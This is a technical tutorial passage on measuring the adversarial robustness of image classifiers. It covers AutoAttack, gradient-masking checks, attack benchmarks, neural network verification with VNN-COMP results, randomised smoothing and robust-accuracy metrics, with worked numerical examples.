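Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning and doesn't depend on who runs it. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

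1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, for 100 steps. Auto-PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best input so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted version of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
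3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, aimed at the same number of classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The DLR loss is the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ as the three highest logits,

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

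With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the loss is −2/3 if class 1 is true and 2/3 if class 2 is. It is positive only when the prediction is wrong. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same, and large logits can't flatten it as they do the cross-entropy. The formula needs at least three classes. For the scaled two-class example, the plain margin loss is enough because its gradient, (−2,000, 1,000), has the right signs.

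Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, the two accuracies differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. They also ran nine tests on six randomised models, testing three of the models at two values of ε. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than reported in every test, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

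The table shows the accuracy of five of the CIFAR-10 networks under each attack. The networks are named after the researchers who published them. The perturbation limit is 8/255 or 0.031 under ℓ∞.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
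| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one of these networks. Even the most dependable, the DLR attack, misses many errors on the Xiao network. That network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its scores jump when the input changes slightly. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

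### Checks, from routine to specific

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues wrote a longer checklist for evaluators. Applying the main checks to the scaled classifier shows what each can and can't detect.

The easiest check is to run the attack for longer. If doubling the number of steps lowers the accuracy, the search had not converged. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. They also recommend at least ten random starts. If a single large step finds more errors than many small ones, the longer search is probably getting stuck. Doubling the steps does not reveal the failure on the scaled classifier, because the search can't move and gives the same result after 20 steps as after 20,000.

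The next check is to raise ε until the attack has to succeed. Accuracy should fall as ε grows and eventually reach zero. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image grey, so accuracy above chance at that budget proves that the search failed. On MNIST, at least half of the digits have an image with a different label within an ℓ2 distance of 9, so the median robust radius cannot exceed 9. PGD on the scaled classifier fails this check, because it finds no error from (0.6, 0.5) at any ε.

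Random search should not find errors that a gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand random perturbations for each. In the two-input example, 0.25% of the ball with ε = 0.25 is misclassified, so 10,000 random points would include about 25 errors, and PGD's failure would be obvious. For real images, this check is informative only when it finds an error, because random noise rarely points in a direction that causes one.

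Gradient-free attacks are a more efficient version of the same test. Some estimate the gradient from changes in the scores, while others, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the predicted class. If they find errors on images that withstood the gradient attack, the gradients are probably masked. The Xiao network is a clear example, with 20.44% accuracy under Square Attack and 32.34% under the best gradient attack. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, but on the one by Mądry and colleagues it lowered accuracy only from 90.57% to 88.56%. A gap this small suggests an incomplete search more than an ineffective defence.

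The evaluator can also try adversarial examples found on another network. The best source is usually the network most similar to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence. For the scaled classifier, the unscaled one is a perfect source, and its adversarial example at (0.35, 0.75) works on the scaled one without further search. Transferred examples should succeed less often than a direct attack, so if they succeed more often, that is another sign of masking.

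All of these attacks should be compared image by image, since two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images.

An adaptive attack requires the most thought, because the evaluator must work out from the design why a standard attack might fail and change the attack accordingly. For the scaled classifier, that means dividing the score by 1,000 or switching to the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence, including any processing of the input, while looking for the one or two components that the rest depends on. They start with the simplest attack and add complications only when it fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose. Carlini and colleagues add two controls. If a defence relies on randomness, the evaluator should fix the random choice and confirm that the attack then succeeds. A new attack should first succeed on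 a model known to be vulnerable.

### Passing the checks

A classifier can pass every check and still have masked gradients. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and expect that completely ineffective defences could satisfy it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs from 2018 as a conclusive test. They were concerned with defences that inject random noise into the network, which can mask gradients without producing those signs.

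Tracking the loss during the search does not establish whether the search failed, either. Durgule recorded similar loss curves, ending only 0.052 apart, for attacks at ε = 0.1 on two networks, one adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at 0.2. This similarity is unsurprising, because the networks' robust accuracies at ε = 0.1 were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The robust accuracies he contrasts with the curves, 8.35% and 68.24%, are for attacks at ε = 0.2.

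His measurements of gradient direction are more useful here. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was more robust despite its less consistent gradients, so erratic gradients alone don't prove masking.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

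PGD and Auto-PGD search for an error within a fixed budget, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Carlini and Wagner's attack does this by maximising the loss minus λ times the size of the perturbation, adjusting λ by repeated bisection. The distance it finds is an upper bound on the robust radius. One run per image is enough to draw the whole curve of accuracy against ε, because the measured accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. Checking whether accuracy falls to zero therefore takes much less computation than with a fixed-budget attack.

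Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. For attacks that take a fixed ε, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded.

Their optimality score compares an attack's accuracy curve with the curve obtained by taking the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the smallest distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in units of 1/255. The area under the best curve is the average distance, 2.5. An attack that finds distances of 2, 2, 4 and 4 has an area of 3, and one that finds nothing below 4 has an area of 4. The score measures how much of the possible reduction the attack achieved:

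$$\frac{4 - 3}{4 - 2.5} \approx 67\%$$

No implementation averaged 100% on either dataset. The best under ℓ∞ was targeted Auto-PGD, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet.

The same attack could score very differently in different software. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library, which by default uses five random starts instead of one and so ran out of queries. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% using the cross-entropy loss, and the AdvLib library's version scored 97% using the DLR loss. One attack in the Foolbox library fooled CIFAR-10 models on only 43% of images under ℓ∞, even with no limit on the perturbation, which is the kind of failure the large-ε check is meant to detect. A report that a model "withstood Auto-PGD" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the implementation, the loss and the number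 of random starts.

### Ensembles with a fixed budget

Since no single attack was best on every image, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. They started with seven attacks, with variants for different losses, target classes and random starts. At each step, an algorithm assigned queries to the attack that raised the average optimality score most per additional query. They used 17 models to build ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and tested the ensembles on 13 other models.

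The comparison with AutoAttack at its usual ε favours AutoAttack, which works at a single ε, while the ensembles aim to do well along the whole curve. With 12,000 queries, the results on the 13 test models were:

| Norm | Models where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ1 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

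Under ℓ2, the ensemble with 4,000 queries already did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models. One ImageNet model's accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble, so AutoAttack had overstated the model's robustness by at least 4.8 points on the 1,000 images tested. Under ℓ∞, the most heavily studied norm, AutoAttack is still slightly better on average. The number of queries AutoAttack used under ℓ∞ varied by model, from 192 per image for one with 0% robust accuracy to 6,691 for one with 67.8%.

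The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles don't give faithful results for models with masked gradients. They also mention two other automated methods: Adaptive-AA, which tunes the settings of AutoAttack's components, and AutoAE, which divides the iterations among several attacks at one ε. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. This is evidence against any fixed procedure, but not against a program that designs a new attack for each defence.

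### What a failed attack leaves unknown

A better attack can lower the measured rate, but it can't show how far that rate still is above the true one. Scionis and colleagues propose a shortcut for comparing two models. They reject a new model as less robust if its curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve. But stronger attacks could lower the established model's curve too. Suppose the measured accuracies are 40% for the new model and 50% for the established one. If the attacks missed errors on 20% of all images for the established model and on none for the new one, the true rates are 40% for the new model and 30% for the established one, so the new model is more robust.

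The optimality score has the same limitation, because it compares attacks only with each other. If every attack in the pool misses the same nearby error, their scores do not drop. Agreement among attacks means little when they share a weakness, as all cross-entropy attacks do on the scaled classifier. The evaluator also cannot calculate a margin of error from ten failed attacks, because they are not a random sample of possible attacks.

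Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so the attacks missed errors on at most 64 of the 10,000 test digits.

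## Proving the condition at a single input

A proof that the prediction is constant covers every input in the ball, whereas an attack examines only some of them. If the proof is correct, no attack within the ball can change the prediction. The proof holds for one network, one input, one norm and one ε.

A verifier is a program that produces such proofs. For an input of class y, it computes, for every wrong class k, a lower bound on $z_y - z_k$ that holds throughout the ball. If all these bounds are positive, the prediction is constant and correct. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verifier sound if the condition holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if it also never returns "unknown".

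### Why exact checking is expensive

A ReLU unit is "on" when it passes on a positive input and "off" when it outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function. Under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, checking the part of the ball where that on–off pattern holds is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of patterns. A network with 300 units, the size of some that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has up to 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90. Many can't occur inside a small ball, but Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) note in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* that the number of linear pieces a network can have grows exponentially with its number of units.

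A violation is easy to confirm. Wurm (2024) explains in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that, given the network's on–off pattern and the winning class, a linear program can check whether some input in the ε-ball produces both. This puts the condition in co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. No short certificate is known in general for a "yes" answer.

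In 2017, Katz and colleagues published a result that it is computationally hard to decide whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found and repaired flaws in the existing proofs, but found no reason to doubt the result. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

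*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows where the hardness comes from by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has m clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Nobody knows a fast general method for doing this.

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The term "a" gets the value 2(a − ½) and "not a" gets 2(½ − a), both cut off below 0 and above 1.
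2. Each clause gets the sum of its three terms, cut off above 1.
3. The output M is the sum over all clauses. Two ReLU units are enough for each cut-off.

When every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. An input with values between 0 and 1 never gives a higher M than the assignment it rounds to. Let M be the score of class A, and let class B have a constant score of m − ½. When every input is ½, M is 0 and the prediction is B. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around this point contains every assignment, so the prediction changes somewhere in the ball exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Because violations also have short certificates, checking the condition is co-NP-complete.

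This describes the worst case, and trained networks could be easier to verify. But the hard cases are not isolated. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time even on networks whose weights have all received small random changes.

### Interval bounds by hand

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by computing bounds that cover many at once. Take a classifier with two ReLU units, the same two that open Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example:

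$$z = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 0.3$$

It predicts class +1 when z is positive. At (0.5, 0.4) the units output 0.9 and 0.1, so z = 0.5.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The first unit's output is then between 0.7 and 1.1. The input of the second is between −0.1 and 0.3, so its output is between 0 and 0.3. The score is lowest when the first output is as low as possible and the second as high as possible:

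$$z \ge 0.7 - 0.3 - 0.3 = 0.1$$

The bound is positive, which proves the condition. The true minimum is 0.3.

With ε = 0.15, the first output can fall to 0.6 and the second can rise to 0.4. The bound is now 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.2. The point is robust, but interval bounds don't prove it because they combine two extremes that can't occur together: the first needs $x_1$ = 0.35 and the second needs $x_1$ = 0.65. The interval bound here is 0.5 − 4ε, so it proves robustness only for ε below 0.125, although the robust radius is 0.25.

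The ball may therefore contain no error even when the bound is negative. The bound becomes looser in deep networks because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

### Linear bounds and splitting

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Let h be the input of a ReLU unit, and suppose it lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit outputs h. If u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Only a unit that can be either on or off, called unstable, needs an approximation. Two straight lines enclose it:

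$$\alpha h \le \text{ReLU}(h) \le \frac{u\,(h - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

In the example with ε = 0.15, the first unit is always on. The second is unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, so its output is at most ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). Substituting this gives

$$z \ge \tfrac13 x_1 + \tfrac53 x_2 - 0.433$$

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.35, 0.25), where it is 0.1. The linear bound proves the point that the interval bound left open.

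At ε = 0.2 the linear bound is −0.05, so it too fails to prove the condition. Branch and bound then splits the problem on the second unit. If the unit is on, the score is $2x_2 - 0.3$, which is at least 0.1 because $x_2$ is at least 0.2. If it is off, the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.3$, which is at least 0.2. Both lower bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof.

| ε | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum | Outcome |
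|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Intervals prove it |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Linear bounds prove it |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 | One split proves it |
| 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.10 | Not robust |

In the last row, the input (0.5, 0.1) has a score of −0.1, and a verifier can stop once it finds this input. For this reason, most verifiers first run an attack such as PGD.

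In a real network, branch and bound keeps splitting until every branch has a positive bound, it finds an error in one of them, or time runs out. With 50 unstable units, the worst case is 2^50 branches, about 10^15. Better bounds let it stop splitting a branch sooner. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to maximize the final bound, and uses the assumptions of each branch to tighten it further. When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the ball into smaller boxes can work better than splitting units.

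### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost and sets a time limit for each problem. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first of seven tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

It won again in July 2026, against twelve others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

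| Task | Network parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| ImageNet images | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

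In some of the bottom row's instances, the attacker can change only a single pixel, so that row may not be the greatest success, even though it looks like it. The number of units that a perturbation makes unstable matters more than the number of parameters. The 138-million-parameter network was also the largest in 2025.

The solved shares are not certified accuracies. To make the test harder, the benchmark's organisers removed the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet images for which simple linear bounds could already prove robustness.

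One entrant, SuperSimple, serves as a baseline for the more elaborate methods. It searches for a counterexample with PGD, then attempts a proof with linear bounds, and never splits the problem into subproblems. It proved 544 instances, while the winner proved 1,982. On the aircraft networks, it proved 54 of a possible 139.

### Certified accuracy on images

To measure certified accuracy, an evaluator runs the verifier on every test image and counts those that are correct with a proof. Kaulen did this for six convolutional networks, which he had trained with a method that keeps interval bounds tight. Ladner and colleagues report the results, all under ℓ∞, with α,β-CROWN allowed 1,000 seconds per image:

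| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

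At 2/255, the 66.04% is about three points above the best figure Zhang and Sun gave for 2023. The wide network appears less robust than the standard one, but this may be only because the verifier couldn't decide some of its images. If all of those images are robust, the wide network's true rate is 74.61%, while the standard network's is at most 72.62%.

At 8/255, the verifier certified 35.49% of the images for Kaulen's network, less than half of the 73.71% that the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues still classified correctly under AutoAttack. Slow verification explains little of this gap, because the verifier left only 1.34% of the images undecided. Kaulen's network is much less robust, and it misclassifies 43% of the images before any attack. Training a network to be easy to verify restricts what it can learn. Bartoldson's model was not trained this way, so a verifier would probably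 leave most of its images undecided.

The computation is also slow. Across the six networks, it reached the time limit on 2,994 images, using almost 35 days of computing time without an answer for any of them.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets around the size limit by changing the classifier. Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the input, asks f for the class, and returns the answer that is most probable over all possible noise:

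$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr\big[f(x + \eta) = k\big]$$

Each entry of η is an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ. Suppose f assigns the noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g then predicts A throughout the ℓ2 ball of radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this value is 2.326 and R is 0.58.

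The proof is based on the worst classifier that f could be. When the input moves by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that assign a share p of the original cloud to A, the one whose share for A falls the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Its share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above ½ as long as r is less than R. The proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so it holds for classifiers of any size.

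No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it in three steps:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a large new batch, say 10,000 copies, and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p from the count and insert it in the formula. If the bound is ½ or less, abstain.

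If 9,930 of the 10,000 copies get the candidate class, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99, which gives a radius of 0.58. An unlucky sample can still produce a radius that is too large. At this confidence level, an evaluator who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten such errors.

The certified radius grows slowly with the number of copies. At σ = 0.25, it is about 0.62 if all of 1,000 copies agree and about 0.95 if all of 100,000 agree. A larger σ extends the radius further, but the added noise makes the images harder for f to classify.

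The guarantee applies to g, not to f, which may have adversarial examples very close to x. Getting the guarantee therefore requires predicting with g, which means running the network on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction. Near the edge of the certified ball, class A may have barely more than half of the probability, so a finite sample will often be too small to identify it reliably as the most likely class.

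Smoothing made certified accuracy possible on full ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. These figures are hard to compare with ℓ∞ results. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 allows each value to change by about 0.33/255, a twelfth of the usual 4/255.

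### How a proof can be wrong

A proof usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, so a valid proof may not hold for the program that people run. For example, suppose a classifier adds 16,777,216 to its single input x, subtracts the same number, and predicts +1 if the result is above 0.5. In exact arithmetic, it predicts +1 at x = 0.9 and is robust there for every ε below 0.4. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum rounds to 16,777,216, so the result is 0 and the prediction is −1.

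Trained networks rarely contain such numbers, and rounding mostly matters when two scores nearly tie. Near ties are common enough that the competition needs rules for them. In earlier years, it accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the input constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute its output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the opposite. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline cases reproducible but do not settle which answer is right.

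A verifier can allow for rounding by slightly widening its bounds. PyRAT's developers say the tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't say so for graphics processors, which most leading tools use for speed. Verifying the rounded computation exactly is even harder in theory, according to work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that Wurm cites.

Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which placed second the year before, gave 94. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave the most, 955, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. These totals include both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples, but only false proofs make a network look more robust than it is.

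False proofs are hard to catch because someone has to find the counterexample that the verifier missed. Two of the benchmarks are designed to catch them. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers. The other, SoundnessBench, contains networks with deliberately hidden errors that PGD is unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed SoundnessBench, and the verifier's only wrong answer was on it.

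On the remaining benchmarks, a false proof can go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark with small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so some of these proofs could be false. The benchmark's proposers had already removed every image for which a strong PGD attack found an error, which left the other tools little chance of finding a counterexample to a false proof.

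Even a program whose proofs are correct can prove the wrong property if it misreads the specification. Until 2026, the competition's format for stating properties had no precise grammar, and each tool used its own code to read it, with slightly different results. The new version has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

A proof is harder to check than a counterexample, because readers currently have to trust the verifier or repeat the work with another one. Some researchers are building verifiers that write out each step of a proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. The competition's organisers want to require such output in the long term.

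## Counting the inputs that satisfy the condition

After running attacks, proofs or both, an evaluator has a result for each test input: a violation, a proof that none exists, or neither. Robust accuracy is a probability over new inputs from the same source, and the evaluator estimates it by the share of the n test inputs at which the classifier is correct throughout the ε-ball:

$$\hat r(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon\big]$$

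The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An evaluator who has only attack results uses 1 for each input where the attack found no error.

The inputs must be ones the network was not trained on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, report that a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 49.46% of the test images under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy on the training images under the same attack was 25 points higher.

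### Ten points by hand

This example uses ten labelled points and a classifier with score $z = 2x_1 - x_2$. An ℓ∞ change of ε moves the score by at most 3ε, so each point's robust radius is the size of its margin divided by 3.

| Margin | Robust radius | Throughout the ball at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | correct |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | correct |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | correct |
| 0.7 | 0.233 | correct |
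| 0.66 | 0.22 | correct |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | prediction changes |
| 0.33 | 0.11 | prediction changes |
| 0.24 | 0.08 | prediction changes |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | prediction changes |
| −0.9 | 0.30 | wrong |

The classifier gets the last point wrong, and no perturbation of size 0.2 corrects the mistake. Four different rates describe these results:

| Rate | Value |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 9/10 |
| Robust accuracy | 5/10 |
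| Share of points with a constant prediction | 6/10 |
| Attack success rate | 4/9 |

The attack success rate has a denominator of 9 because an attack can't turn a prediction wrong if it is wrong already. The rates are connected by

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

which gives 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

Repeating the count for other values of ε gives a curve. Robust accuracy is 9/10 at ε = 0, 7/10 at 0.1, 5/10 at 0.2, 2/10 at 0.35 and zero beyond 0.5. The area under this curve is the average radius, about 0.203 if the misclassified point is given a radius of 0. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against using this area to compare models with different clean accuracies. Leaving out the misclassified point would raise the average to 0.226, although the classifier's behaviour around the other nine points is the same.

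### Frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues proposed two statistics in 2016 that separate how often a classifier fails from how close the failures are. Adversarial frequency is the probability that the robust radius is at most ε, and adversarial severity is the average radius among the inputs where that happens:

$$\phi(f,\varepsilon) = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\rho(f,x) \le \varepsilon\big], \qquad \mu(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\rho(f,x) \mid \rho(f,x) \le \varepsilon\big]$$

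At ε = 0.2, the ten points have a frequency of 4/10 and a severity of (0.15 + 0.11 + 0.08 + 0.04)/4 = 0.095. This definition compares predictions with the original prediction instead of the true label, so the misclassified point counts as a success because its prediction never changes within the ball. Counting it as a failure would raise the frequency to 5/10.

A small μ means severe failures, since the nearest error is then close to the input. Bastani and colleagues regard frequency as the more important statistic and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. Severity alone can mislead. If further training raises the radius of the sixth point from 0.15 to 0.25 and leaves the others unchanged, the frequency falls to 3/10, but μ falls from 0.095 to 0.077, which looks like a deterioration only because the mildest failure is no longer included in the average.

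For a deep network, an attack gives an upper bound on each radius. The frequency estimated from these bounds is therefore either exact or too low. The estimated severity can be too high, because the attack may overstate some distances, or too low, because it may miss the more distant failures altogether.

### What goes in the denominator

Jung and Szyller define robust accuracy over the full test set and attack success rate over the inputs that the network initially classifies correctly. Many papers report only one of the two. If the attack success rate is 40%, robust accuracy is 57% when clean accuracy is 95%, but 36% when clean accuracy is 60%.

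The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In the AutoAttack results of Croce and Hein, the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, while one by Wong and colleagues has 83.34% and 43.21%. Mądry's network is 0.8 points better on robust accuracy, but Wong's is better on attack success rate. The attacks succeeded on 48.2% of the images Wong's network initially classified correctly, compared with 49.5% for Mądry's. Because attack success rate covers only these images, a network can score better on it by misclassifying difficult images before any attack. Robust accuracy is the better measure for a user who needs correct answers under attack.

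Papers also differ in their definition of a successful attack. Targeted attacks can succeed much less often than untargeted attacks on the same images.

Jung and Szyller's experiment suggests how much the result depends on which inputs an evaluator counts. They gave wrong labels to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, choosing ones that seemed to lie near a decision boundary, and trained a network adversarially. Within 8/255, their attack restored the original label for 91.10% of the relabeled images that the network had learned to mislabel. On ordinary images, a targeted attack succeeded only 36.82% of the time. A gap is to be expected, because the relabeled images were chosen for being near a boundary and their original labels were correct. The experiment shows that an attack can succeed on almost all inputs in one group even when the average success rate is moderate, but it doesn't show how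 common such inputs are in ordinary data.

### Combining attacks input by input

An input counts as a failure if any attack on it succeeds. Suppose one attack finds errors at the ten-point example's sixth and seventh points, and another finds errors at the seventh, eighth and ninth. Their separate estimates of robust accuracy are 7/10 and 6/10. Together they find errors at four points, which lowers the estimate to 5/10.

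Write $s_a(i)$ = 1 if the classifier is still correct at input i after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The combined estimate takes the minimum over attacks before averaging over inputs, and it can never exceed the best single attack's estimate:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_a s_a(i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_a(i)$$

On one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks in AutoAttack gave robust accuracy estimates of 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77%. The combined estimate was 26.93%, so the best single attack missed errors that another attack found on 217 images. Averaging the four estimates would have given 48.8%. Croce and colleagues mention that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for averaging over attacks.

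Evaluators can save time by running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. For a deterministic classifier, this gives the same count as running every attack on every image. A classifier that uses random numbers may classify the same image differently on different runs, so the evaluator must first decide what counts as a correct prediction. This is one reason Croce and colleagues exclude such classifiers from their leaderboard.

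### Sampling error

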